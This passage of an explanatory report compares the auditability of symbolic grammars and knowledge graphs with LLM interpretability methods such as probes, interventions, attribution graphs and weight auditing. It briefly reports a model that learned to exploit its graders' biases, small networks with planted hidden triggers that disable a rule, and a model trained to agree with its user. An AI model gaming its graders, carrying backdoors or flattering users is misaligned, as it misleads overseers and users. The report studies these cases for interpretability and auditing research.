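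The reader has lost less than in the example about happiness, because the words are still there. If G5 could also become "cat" or "idea", many English speakers would guess that it stands for nouns. Most word classes in a large grammar would be recognisable this way. The more abstract categories are harder to identify. G2 could mean "noun phrase" or just "subject", and the reader can't tell which from these six rules, because G2 appears only at the start of a sentence.

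Readers also bring their own expectations to the names. Someone who sees the label N will expect a word that can have a plural and follow an adjective, although the toy grammar contains neither plurals nor adjectives. These expectations can mislead. If someone swapped the labels N and V throughout the grammar, the program would still produce "this dog runs", but a reader would find "dog" listed as a verb. Feature names also rely on the reader's knowledge. A program that enforces agreement only checks whether two values conflict, and nothing in the grammar connects the value "singular" with there being one dog.

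Names have a similar double role on the Semantic Web, a set of standards for publishing data that programs can link together. Formally they are arbitrary, but people often choose them to be meaningful to other people, as de Rooij, Beek and colleagues note in *Are Names Meaningful?*

Programs can sometimes work out a suitable name for a relation from the rules alone. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), language models suggested names for unnamed relations in logical rules, and four models scored the suggestions. In rules about grandparents, all four gave full marks to the correct name, "parent". In rules about cousins, the suggestions included the correct name, "siblings", and the incorrect name "parent". Two of the four gave full marks to "differentParents", which the paper does not count as correct.

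### Names and reasons in a learned grammar

The program Van Eecke and Beuls used to learn their English grammar generates its category names automatically. It names a category "tell(verb)" because "tell" has just appeared as a verb in its input. When it checks whether it already has a construction, it ignores differences in category names.

If someone replaced all the labels in this grammar with codes, readers could easily recover some of them, such as tell(verb), because that construction would still require the dictionary form "tell" and the word class "verb". But if arg0, arg1 and arg2 became r1, r2 and r3, a reader would see only that the first noun phrase after "told" gets r3 and the second gets r2. To learn that r3 is the hearer, the reader would need PropBank's definitions, which are not part of the grammar. The reader would also have to guess from the links of the sense tell.01 whether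 it meant passing on information or telling things apart.

The reason for a construction is even harder to find. Each MYCIN rule had an author who could at least try to explain it. A learned construction is in the grammar because the program found an annotated sentence that required it, and people chose the texts, the annotation and the learning method. The grammar's frequency counts do not identify the sentences. For example, the count of 650 for give.01 with a double object does not show how many examples came from news reports and how many from telephone calls.

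Several kinds of record would supply what is missing:

| What an inspector wants to know | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Which sentences produced this construction or link? | A list of sentence numbers stored with each count, and access to the texts |
| Why is this phrase Arg2 and not Arg1? | PropBank's definitions and the annotation guidelines, in the versions the annotators used |
| Why did the annotators choose this sense? | Each annotator's choice, with any notes and disagreements |
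| Why did the program divide the sentence this way? | The parser's version and its output for that sentence |
| Why did a linguist add or change this rule? | A change history with reasons and the sentences that prompted the change |

The sentence numbers would take up only a few megabytes. The program learned from 372,527 uses of event words, and each use involved three constructions, so about 1.1 million numbers would cover the whole grammar.

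For hand-written grammars, the change history matters most. Flickinger's 2018 paper on the English Resource Grammar comes close to giving the kind of rationale Clancey recommended. It explains what was wrong with the old treatment of plural compounds and acknowledges that the new rules accept "flowers garden". Someone who read only the rules might think they accept it by mistake.

### What a reader can do without the reason

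Defenders of explicit rules can reply that people don't need to know the reason for a rule before they challenge it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that in 1973 the medical researcher G. Anthony Gorry wanted expert systems to identify the steps and facts they had used, so that an expert could correct them. MYCIN met this demand, since a doctor who had never heard of chelation could find the tetracycline rule, compare it with a textbook, and have someone change the age or delete the rule. Even Clancey's criticism depended on being able to read the rules and see that the condition about age was there only to prevent a silly question.

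The reply also works for learned grammars. An English speaker can object to the entry that treats "What does this tell us…?" as a case of telling things apart, without knowing who annotated the sentence. Deleting one link would remove the entry. A reader can't object to a single weight in an LLM in the same way.

But deleting a rule is easier than knowing whether to delete it, because without a record of the reasons, a maintainer can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception. If a maintainer removed the age condition from rule 535 because age is not evidence about bacteria, MYCIN would start asking whether toddlers were alcoholics, which would be merely annoying. A maintainer who saw that tetracycline worked well against a child's infection, and found no harm mentioned in the rule, might delete the one line that protected children's teeth.

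## How much can be seen inside a large language model?

Premise 4 of the argument for symbolic grammars is that an LLM has no meaningful units, no intelligible record of its steps, and no parts that a person can repair without disturbing the rest. This view is still common. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that LLMs remain "black-box" models in general. But since 2025 researchers have located some grammatical knowledge inside LLMs and traced some of their answers step by step.

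Many tests of grammar don't look inside the model. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 models sentences such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and measured whether "let alone" made a model more likely to continue with the statement that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one, rather than harder. Because a model might prefer the sensible statement anyway, the study compared the result with that for the same sentence with "or" in place of "let alone". Several modest-sized models passed, but models trained on only about as much text as a person encounters failed every test of meaning. Such a test shows that a model can handle the construction, but not where or in what form the model stores it, whereas an inspector could look up the construction's entry in a construction grammar.

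To look inside a large language model, researchers mostly study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every text, activations change with every word.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of nearly every one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion, for example, turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible".

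They ran all the sentences through an LLM and saved its activations at the last token of each one as a vector h. The probe turns this vector into a probability:

P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, an LLM from Meta, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the LLM.

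Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had constructed, including 67,000 pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probe for Llama 3.1 8B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 84 percent of pairs, while the LLM itself assigned it the higher probability per token in 78 percent. The probe also did better on subject-verb agreement, at 94 percent against 82, but worse on sentences with omitted words, at 78 percent against 86.

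The probes were also worse than the probabilities at telling "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle", where both are grammatical but only one is plausible. This suggests that the probes detect grammar more than plausibility. A probe trained only on English worked to some extent in other languages. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, it picked the right sentence in 75 percent of Chinese pairs, compared with 62 percent for the probabilities.

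These results don't show that the LLM uses the information when it writes. The activations could distinguish the two kinds of sentence as a by-product of some other computation, and the model's output might be the same without that distinction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe also produces a score, not a rule. It might give "The cats licked itself" a probability of 0.1 without indicating that the pronoun is the problem.

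### Interventions

Researchers can find out whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and watching the output. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with a classic topic in syntax. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked" even though it comes earlier, and the usual place for an object is empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. They generally assume that several constructions share this mechanism:

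| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

After "I know who the man liked" the sentence can end, while "I know that the man liked" still needs an object. Boguraev and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from the first sentence into the second, and checked whether the model now expected a full stop instead of "him". The intervention replaces the vector b from the sentence without a gap with:

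b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here s is the vector at the same point in the sentence with a gap, and a is a direction of length 1 that a training program searches for. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with b = (2, 5), s = (9, 4) and a = (1, 0). The result would be (9, 5), with the first number from s and the second from b. In a real model, the direction usually combines many of the numbers.

The experiment covered seven constructions in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. In single-clause sentences, directions had a significantly larger effect on constructions left out of their training than on two control tasks, including subject-verb agreement. If questions and clefts relied on separate mechanisms, a direction learned from questions should have no effect on clefts. The models therefore have something like the shared mechanism that linguists had proposed.

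However, this mechanism is less uniform than a rule. The effect was weaker when the researchers trained a direction on "who" and tested it on "what", although the usual linguistic accounts treat the two alike. It also depended on how common a construction was, and the model tended to process rare constructions using mechanisms from similar common ones. Directions trained on one-clause sentences worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences. An inspector who knew only that the model has a filler-gap mechanism would not have predicted any of these exceptions.

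An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that a particular internal state affects the output. But Boguraev and colleagues had to know what they were looking for and write matching pairs of sentences from templates, and they tested only English. The same limits apply to Yao and colleagues' search for the components behind "is" and "are" in a small LLM. Neither method would alert an inspector to a mechanism that nobody had thought to test.

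### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method that requires no prior guess about what to look for. The main obstacle is that a single neuron in an LLM typically responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the layers that contain the neurons. This network has far more units, but only a few are active at a time. These units are called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing. If the texts that activate a feature most strongly are all about Texas, a researcher labels it "Texas".

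Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For a given prompt, their program draws an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each one affects the others and the output. When the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". The graph, after the researchers had grouped similar features and removed minor ones, contained these two paths:

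```
Dallas  → Texas         → say "Austin"
capital → say a capital → say "Austin"
```

It also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The graph, which looks a lot like a derivation, describes the imitation rather than Claude itself. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's companion paper on the method, calls the imitation a "replacement model". Rudin's objection to explanations by imitation applies here, since the replacement could reach "Austin" through different steps. Lindsey and colleagues addressed this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals, and when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model also goes through an intermediate step about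 the state.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs, which are the ones they published, capture a small fraction of what the model does. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to confirm it with interventions.

The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so the graphs include error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the replacement model matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because the error nodes make up the difference. Error nodes can't be interpreted, so the match doesn't show how much of the answer has been explained.

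Researchers measure this with a replacement score, which estimates how much of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through features alone. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported an average score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for a new way of training the features, compared with 0.577 for an older one. By this measure, nearly two fifths of the influence still passes through something unreadable. The features may also differ less from ordinary neurons than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many of them "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle.

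The graphs of March 2025 also didn't explain attention. They could show that information had moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model had attended to that word. This is a serious gap for grammar, because subject-verb agreement depends on attention to earlier words. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. The website Neuronpedia now produces graphs with readable attention units for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with public weights.

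Outsiders can use these tools too. Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method. But outsiders cannot draw these graphs for models whose weights are secret, such as Claude.

### Models that are easier to read

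Saba's central claim was that none of an LLM's billions of weights means anything on its own. Whether this is true depends on how engineers train the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained with most of the weights forced to be zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. The researchers looked for the smallest part of a network that could still perform a simple task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed one of these parts and left the rest intact, performance on the task collapsed, which confirms that the network needed it.

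*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) then examined the weights one by one. Weights of zero have no effect and need no explanation, and a substantial fraction of the rest could be explained individually. The same was not true of ordinary models, so Saba is right about the LLMs people use but wrong that the problem lies in the architecture itself.

The readable, sparse models are far less capable than commercial LLMs. OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", mathematical translations between the sparse model's activations and those of an existing ordinary model. An inspector might then study a computation in the sparse model and apply the explanation to the ordinary one, but an inaccurate bridge would make that explanation less reliable.

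### Tracing an output to the training text

An inspector can also look for the training text behind an answer instead of following the computation. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool covered in Barez and colleagues' survey, does this for the OLMo models, whose training text is public. It searches for maximal matching spans, the longest stretches of an output that also occur word for word in the training text. If a model writes "He can't boil an egg, let alone cook dinner for twelve", the tool might find "can't boil an egg, let alone" in a blog post and display the post.

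A match can help detect copied text or check where a claim appears, but it doesn't show that the blog post caused the output. That depends on what the model would have written if its developers had left the post out. Scivetti and colleagues counted 4,261 occurrences of "let alone" per billion tokens in the training text of OLMo 3. Wang and colleagues put the training of the 7-billion-weight version at six trillion tokens, which would mean roughly 25 million occurrences. Removing one would almost certainly not change the output. However, a cookbook that shares no phrase with the output may have helped the model learn that cooking dinner for twelve is harder than cooking an egg.

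Barez and colleagues also discuss methods for addressing the causal question. Some estimate how the weights would change if a training example counted for more or less, and others train models on different selections of the data and compare them. Fully retraining a model for every document would take far too much computation, so in practice the answers are estimates.

In Van Eecke and Beuls's construction grammar, knowledge is tied much more closely to the training text. Almost half of the constructions were each learned from a single use in that text. If someone deleted the sentence containing that use and ran the learning program again, the new grammar would normally lack the construction.

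### Can an LLM read the weights?

A program might be able to read the billions of weights that a person can't. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, an LLM, the complete weights of small neural networks and asked it to find and repair their flaws. These networks, which were not language models, decided whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automated planning or needed a human. They were supposed to follow four written rules. Under one rule, a request needed a human if its limit on the dose to the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.

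The researchers planted a flaw in each of 18 networks, which had 433 parameters apiece. Some networks ignored one of the rules, some applied the spinal cord rule with a threshold off by 3 units of dose, and some had a hidden trigger that disabled a rule in a narrow range of cases. Opus 5.5 had no tools and could not run the networks. It correctly named the broken rule in 16 of the 18, including all 15 without a hidden trigger.

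It was much less reliable with healthy networks. It cleared one of five at the first attempt and another only in a repeated audit that took 38 minutes. It cleared a third only as a "tentative reading" after its time ran out, reported a nonexistent flaw in the fourth, and reached no verdict on the fifth. It also found only one of the three triggers. An inspector could therefore use it to find some faults but not to certify that a network has none.

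Testing from outside was faster. A program that compared the networks' decisions with the rules on almost 400,000 requests separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones in less than a second. When Opus 5.5 could test up to 150 requests of its choice without seeing the weights, it again detected only one of the three triggers, but it detected each of the other kinds of flaw in two to three minutes. Simple statistics also found the ignored rules and wrong thresholds, although the researchers chose these statistics with the kinds of flaw already in mind.

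The method is also far from working on an LLM. Each weight takes about ten characters to print, so printing Llama 3.1 405B would take around four trillion characters. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a study by Takehi and colleagues in which another LLM, GPT-6 Astra, received two copies of a language model with 270 million weights and could not identify from the weights which copy had learned to agree with its user.

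### Does a repair stay local?

The clinical networks are a good test of local repair, because the four rules specify the right answer for every request. Opus 5.5 repaired all 16 flaws it had found, changing a median of three parameters. When the repairs were checked on about 420,000 requests, 14 had made no correct decision wrong, and the other two had made 2 and 18 wrong. Conventional retraining also fixed the networks, but it changed nearly every parameter, whereas a physicist could read and check a change to three numbers. However, some of the small edits contained such large weights that the network failed when it ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save time. In most of these cases, it then sent every request to automated planning.

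A similar check is impossible for an LLM because nobody has a complete set of right answers for it. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas. The edit is too narrow if the model still places the Texas governor's office in Austin, and too broad if the answer for Oklahoma's capital changes too. Tests can reveal such errors only on the questions they include. Both errors are likely in ordinary LLMs because one weight can take part in many mechanisms and one answer can depend on several paths. An edit to the path from "Texas" to "Austin" might leave the shortcut from "Dallas" intact.

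Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in a model that had learned to satisfy known biases in the programs that graded its answers, one of which favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The attribution graph contained features for the graders' biases, but other paths, active in any recipe, contributed more to the answer. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables" but left the stronger paths in place, and these might lead the model to suggest chocolate again in another recipe.

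Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that tools of this kind can explain what an LLM does but can't change it systematically. Yang notes that model editing works only for specific behaviours and needs labelled examples of each. Yang also cites Basu and colleagues, who found a large gap between what a model represented internally and what it wrote, and could not reliably close it by adjusting the model's activations. Yang is arguing for a rival approach that combines neural networks with symbols, but the "Sacramento" experiment does not refute the criticism, since it changed one answer to one prompt and left the weights unchanged.

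### No list of what the model knows

An inspector of the construction grammar could establish that "explain" never occurs in a particular double object pattern by checking 44 entries. No method can establish such an absence in an LLM. If a probe finds no trace of a construction, the model may still contain the information in a form the probe can't detect. If none of the 30 million features represents the construction, the imitation may have missed it, or several features may represent it together. Barez and colleagues also list unstable features as a known problem, since training the same tool again from a different random start can produce a different set. There is therefore no definitive inventory to check. Even if there were, a person who spent a minute on each feature would need 500,000 hours, compared with 678 for the grammar.

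This matters most when an auditor wants to show that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say that if a search with their tools found no dangerous reasoning, this would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

Premise 4 is too strong. Researchers have found meaningful units in LLMs and traced some outputs through them. This required specialist tools, access to the weights and hours of work per prompt. They have not shown that repairs to an LLM stay local. A grammar's units and derivations are available in full from the start, while an LLM's have to be discovered, and an unknown amount is still undiscovered.

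## Do symbolic grammars do enough of the work for the comparison to count?

A grammar's readability is only a reason to prefer it to an LLM if the grammar can do the job. The English grammar of Van Eecke and Beuls has one job, which is to find the events in a sentence and their participants. To measure how well it works, Van Eecke and Beuls set aside 1,000 random utterances, learned a new grammar from the other 153,391, and compared its output with the annotators' labels word by word:

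| What counts as correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sense, such as have.03 | 76.15 | 76.36 | 76.25 |
| The right word in any sense, such as "have" | 79.85 | 80.07 | 79.96 |

Precision is the percentage of the program's labels that agree with the annotators', and recall is the percentage of the annotators' labels that the program found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

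Choosing the wrong sense of the right word lowers the grammar's score by less than four points. Most of its errors must therefore have other causes, such as a missed event or a phrase in the wrong role.

Van Eecke and Beuls describe these scores as a baseline. They did not tune the search heuristics or remove rare constructions, and either step might improve the results. They also don't report how a neural system performs on the same utterances. Scores from other tests on the same texts would be hard to compare with these, because scores depend heavily on whether expressions of time and place count and whether a phrase with one word missing gets partial credit. The scores also don't measure the readable constructions alone, because a neural parser first divides each sentence into phrases.

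The benefits office that wants to know who paid whom could still choose fairly by giving the grammar and an LLM the same letters and counting each one's errors. If the LLM made fewer, the office would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a record of which constructions led to each result. About a quarter of this grammar's labels are wrong, so it would almost certainly miss the contractor's target of 95 percent of letters.

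### Does language consist of rules?

Tuning may not be enough if languages don't consist of rules. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that they don't. They define a rule as a general pattern with variables that any member of a category can fill. Under one such rule, a colour word and a noun together describe things that are both. This works for "green cube", but green tea is more yellow than green, Cambridge blue is green, and a green card offers a path to US citizenship. Similarly, "think twice" means to hesitate, which counters other researchers' claim that anyone who learns a new verb, "dax", will immediately understand "dax twice". Rules also permit sentences that English speakers avoid, such as "Explain him the problem".

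Weissweiler and colleagues propose that speakers instead know hundreds of thousands of constructions, many of them tied to particular words. The slots in these constructions are flexible. For example, "ago" normally follows a period of time, but people understand "three rest stops ago" by treating the rest stops as a measure of time.

If this is right, a readable set of rules may still misdescribe English. But that is mainly an objection to the rules' accuracy. An auditor needs to understand the system, and the rules can explain it even if they describe English badly. For example, a grammar that treated "green tea" like "green cube" would be wrong about English, but a reader could see exactly why the program made that mistake.

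This criticism also applies to some grammars more than others. The English Resource Grammar's rule for plural compounds, which accepts "flowers garden", overgeneralises in just the way that Weissweiler and colleagues describe. Van Eecke and Beuls's grammar is much closer to what Weissweiler and colleagues propose. It has tens of thousands of constructions, records how often each one occurs, and uses links between them to keep "explain" out of the double object pattern. Weissweiler and colleagues even accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case.

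Linguists who write symbolic grammars can reply that exceptions can be explicit too. Lexical Functional Grammar, which dates from around 1980, puts much of a language's detail in the entries for individual words, and the English Resource Grammar has a type for the peculiar requirements of "incumbent". The examples about green things show that a few general rules can't cover English, but a longer list could include green tea and green cards.

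The longer list would be harder to read, though. At one minute each, 200,000 constructions would take more than 3,300 hours to read. A list also can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet. To make sense of "three rest stops ago", a program has to work out what rest stops have in common with hours, and Weissweiler and colleagues name sensitivity to similarity as one way constructions differ from rules. The word vectors that Verheyen and colleagues added to their grammar gave it some of this sensitivity, but nobody can interpret the individual numbers in those vectors.

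Researchers in language processing disagree about how much explicit rules matter. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a survey of 79 researchers in which 87 percent thought language models were not good enough at building the meaning of a whole from its parts. Only 39 percent thought doing so required explicit symbolic rules.

### Errors that a grammar cannot make

Many of the errors people fear from LLMs can't occur in a grammar, because a grammar doesn't perform the tasks in which they arise. Suppose the benefits office also uses an LLM to answer questions, and the LLM writes "You have 60 days to appeal" when the limit is 30. A grammar would analyse this sentence the same way as the correct one, since only the number differs. The grammar contains nothing about deadlines, so an inspector could read all 40,688 constructions without learning which sentence is true.

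A grammar can't detect harmful advice either. "Give your toddler tetracycline" is a well-formed command, and recognizing the harm requires knowing what the drug does to teeth. Biased judgements arise when a system decides something about people, such as which applicants seem honest, and a grammar makes no such decisions. LLMs also increasingly work as agents, whose outputs are actions that can be impossible to reverse, as Yang points out. An agent that makes payments needs a goal and a way to choose between actions, and a grammar has neither.

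Symbolic grammars avoid these errors because their task is narrow, not because their rules are readable. A neural parser that only divides sentences into phrases can't give harmful advice either, although its weights are as unreadable as an LLM's.

Grammars also have risks. If the program records an applicant as the lender when the applicant was the borrower, the office may refuse a payment. Such errors may also affect some people more than others. Van Eecke and Beuls's grammar was learned from sources such as news, talk shows, weblogs and emails, and it may lack patterns that are common in letters from people who are still learning English. An inspector could confirm that a pattern is missing, but the office would have to test letters from different groups to find out who is harmed by the gaps.

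To take on more of an LLM's tasks, a grammar would need a store of facts and a program that draws conclusions from them. Two systems published in 2026 as "language models" combine explicit structures with knowledge about the world.

### The Interaction Language Model

*An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains how one physical phenomenon leads to another. Despite its name, it does not model sentences. It has a vocabulary of 782 terms related to diffusion, the spreading of particles from one place to another, and stores its knowledge as a graph with 635 arrows between them. An arrow from "temperature gradient" to "diffusion" means that the literature describes the gradient as leading to diffusion.

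An LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extracted the arrows. It went through scientific papers paragraph by paragraph, listed causes with their effects, and gave each pair a confidence value between 0 and 1. In the end, 145 papers contributed at least one arrow. For an arrow from u to v, the program calculates a weight w and a score p:

w(u → v) = number of supporting papers + sum of the confidence values

p(u → v) = w(u → v) / total weight of all arrows that start at u

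When a user asks how a temperature gradient leads to mass transfer, the system returns this chain:

temperature gradient → diffusion → mass transfer

The left-hand arrow has a weight of 23.6 and a score of 0.432, so it carries 43 percent of the total weight of the 15 arrows that start at "temperature gradient". The score is a share of the evidence, not a physical probability. The system also prints up to three of the paragraphs behind each arrow, so a physicist can check whether they support the claim. The grammar of Van Eecke and Beuls keeps only counts, so the graph is easier to audit in this respect.

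Explicit numbers can also help readers find mistakes in a system's documentation. Ganguly and colleagues report that the arrow from diffusion to mass transfer has a weight of 10.3 and five supporting paragraphs. But five paragraphs can come from at most five papers and add at most 5 in confidence, so the weight could not exceed 10. The reported five is probably the number of papers rather than paragraphs.

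If the graph contains no route between two terms, the system is supposed to return a failure message. Ganguly and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.7, a later LLM from the same company, which worked without the graph:

| Type of query | Number | Handled correctly by the graph system | Handled correctly by Claude alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain that the graph supports | 36 | 34 | 33 |
| Adversarial queries, most of which should get no answer | 66 | 46 | 25 |
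| Misspelled, alternative or unrelated terms | 39 | 17 | 33 |
| No route in the graph | 31 | 26 | 0 |

Claude produced a chain for all 31 queries without a route. Ganguly and colleagues call these chains fabricated, but a route can exist in nature even if it is missing from the 635 arrows. One query asked how a surface reaction leads to adsorption, in which particles stick to a surface. Claude answered that the reaction uses up material at the surface, creating a concentration gradient that brings in more material, which then sticks. Ganguly and colleagues object that this reverses the standard order, in which adsorption comes before the reaction. But a reaction could plausibly draw in new material this way, so the missing route doesn't prove Claude wrong.

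They also report that only 4 of the 568 steps in Claude's chains matched an arrow in the graph. This is mostly because Claude did not use the graph's terms. In a sample of 15 chains, 81 percent of the steps cited real laws, textbooks or papers. A reader could look these up, but only one by one, whereas the graph system presents its evidence in a fixed form.

The narrow vocabulary that makes this possible is also the system's main weakness. The system solved only 1 of 14 queries that used another name for a familiar term, such as "apparent viscosity" for "viscosity", which Claude matched easily. A closed list of terms lets a system reject "cryptocurrency", but the system may also reject a legitimate synonym that isn't on the list.

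An inspector also can't reliably predict what the whole system will do by reading the graph. The system accepted chains for 5 of the 31 queries that Ganguly and colleagues had designed to have no supported path to the goal, although they write that such chains cannot be produced. They explain that some of the chains ran through weakly connected parts of the graph. Either those connections existed and the queries were not impossible after all, or they didn't and the program's checks failed. The system also failed on all eight queries in which a single arrow joined the two terms but the starting term was missing from the training examples of a small neural network that proposes chains. An inspector who had read only the graph would have expected it to answer all eight correctly.

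Adding an LLM referee, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge the plausibility of each chain raised correct refusals from 26 to 29 of 31 but lowered correct answers to queries the graph supports from 34 to 29 of 36. The referee's judgements are not backed by source paragraphs, and Ganguly and colleagues exclude them from the part of the system they call auditable.

### Gyan

Gyan, from an American company of the same name, is much broader. Srinivasan, Jatav and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Gyan* as an explainable language model that does not use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. It represents the meaning of a text using theories of semantic roles and rhetorical structure. For example, in "The trial ended early because two patients fell ill", semantic roles identify who fell ill, and rhetorical structure identifies the illness as the reason the trial ended. The company's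 US patent, which Srinivasan and Jatav (2024) describe in *Explainable natural language understanding platform*, adds that the system can bring in general knowledge about a concept and does not derive meanings from statistics about which words occur together.

Gyan scored 89.9 percent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many school, university and professional subjects, and 87.08 percent on PubMedQA. In PubMedQA, a system answers yes, no or maybe to a question about a medical paper, given its abstract. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that a single human rater scored 78.0 percent on this test. But PubMedQA is a poor guide to general ability. In *BioMedLM* (2024), a specialised model with 1.5 billion weights scored 81.0 percent, while the far more capable GPT-4 scored 75.2. Thapa, Wu and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Knowledge* that only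 32.8 percent of the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks require reasoning in several steps.

The MMLU result is more surprising, because MMLU questions don't come with a text that contains the answer. Fierce Healthcare's *'Hallucination-free' research tool Gyan AI launches for healthcare, life sci enterprises* reports that the company does not pretrain Gyan on any data and that clients choose the documents it draws on. To answer exam questions in chemistry or law, Gyan must get the facts from somewhere, so its score depends on those sources as well as on how it analyses language. To explain the 89.9 percent, an outsider would need to know which documents Gyan had used.

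Joy Dasgupta, the company's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the approach avoids hallucinations and bias. CRN's *GyanAI launches explainable language model and research Engine* reports that Gyan can't generate misinformation or be manipulated with biased training data, because its language model is independent of content. This reasoning treats a property of the language component as a property of the whole system. If a hospital gave Gyan a guideline with the wrong dose, a faithful answer would repeat the wrong dose. The doctor could trace the error to the guideline, which is an advantage over an LLM that answers from its weights, but might do so only after the patient had taken the drug.

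Gyan also avoids some of an LLM's risks by doing less. Fierce Healthcare calls it "not exactly generative", since it compiles reports from its sources without making up new words. Clients run it on their own systems, where they can test it, and the company promises to explain how it reaches its results. But an explanation of one result gives clients much less than access to all the rules and facts that determine the other results.

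### Readability and scale

At a minute per arrow, a person could read the Interaction Language Model's whole graph in less than eleven hours. But the graph covers a single topic, and each of the 145 papers contributed an average of about four arrows. At that rate, a million papers would yield more than four million arrows, which would take about 35 years of full-time work to read, although overlap between papers would reduce the number of arrows.

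Even a person who had read every arrow would not know everything that follows from them. To connect higher pressure with diffusion, the system builds this chain:

higher pressure → compression → porosity → diffusion

The three arrows are based on one, three and two papers respectively, and no single paper has to support the whole chain. The arrows have no plus or minus sign, so the chain doesn't show whether higher pressure speeds up diffusion or slows it down. A reader would have to find that out from the paragraphs and check that they all concern similar materials and conditions.

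Someone also has to build such a store of knowledge. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* describes the effort of writing dictionaries and ontologies (organised inventories of concepts and their relations) by hand as the "knowledge bottleneck" of knowledge-based AI. It proposes that a language model suggest new entries whenever OntoAgent, a symbolic system for interpreting language, finds a gap. A program then checks the suggestions against the constraints in the ontology. This check might reject an entry for "defrost" that allowed people to defrost an idea, but it could not detect a wrong temperature for storing chicken unless the ontology already contained the right one.

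Developers can also use a neural network for the cases that symbolic rules do not cover. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for Interactive World Modeling*, combine the two to predict what happens after an action in simulated environments, including an online shop. They trained the network only on the cases outside the rules, which halved the training data without reducing accuracy. An inspector can read the rules for the cases they cover, but the other predictions depend on the network's weights.

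*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes combined systems as typically interpretable by design if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in both parts. A graph of 635 arrows can meet the first condition. A knowledge base large enough to answer questions about benefits law, antibiotics and frozen chicken would have far more facts to combine, and its conclusions might be as hard to predict as those of a large grammar.

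## Can a grammar vouch for a result when an opaque model did part of the work?

Most of the large systems described so far contain a neural network, so any explanation of how they reach their results has a gap where the network was used. A user may still be able to confirm a result, because checking an answer can be much easier than following how a program found it.

### Answers that come with evidence

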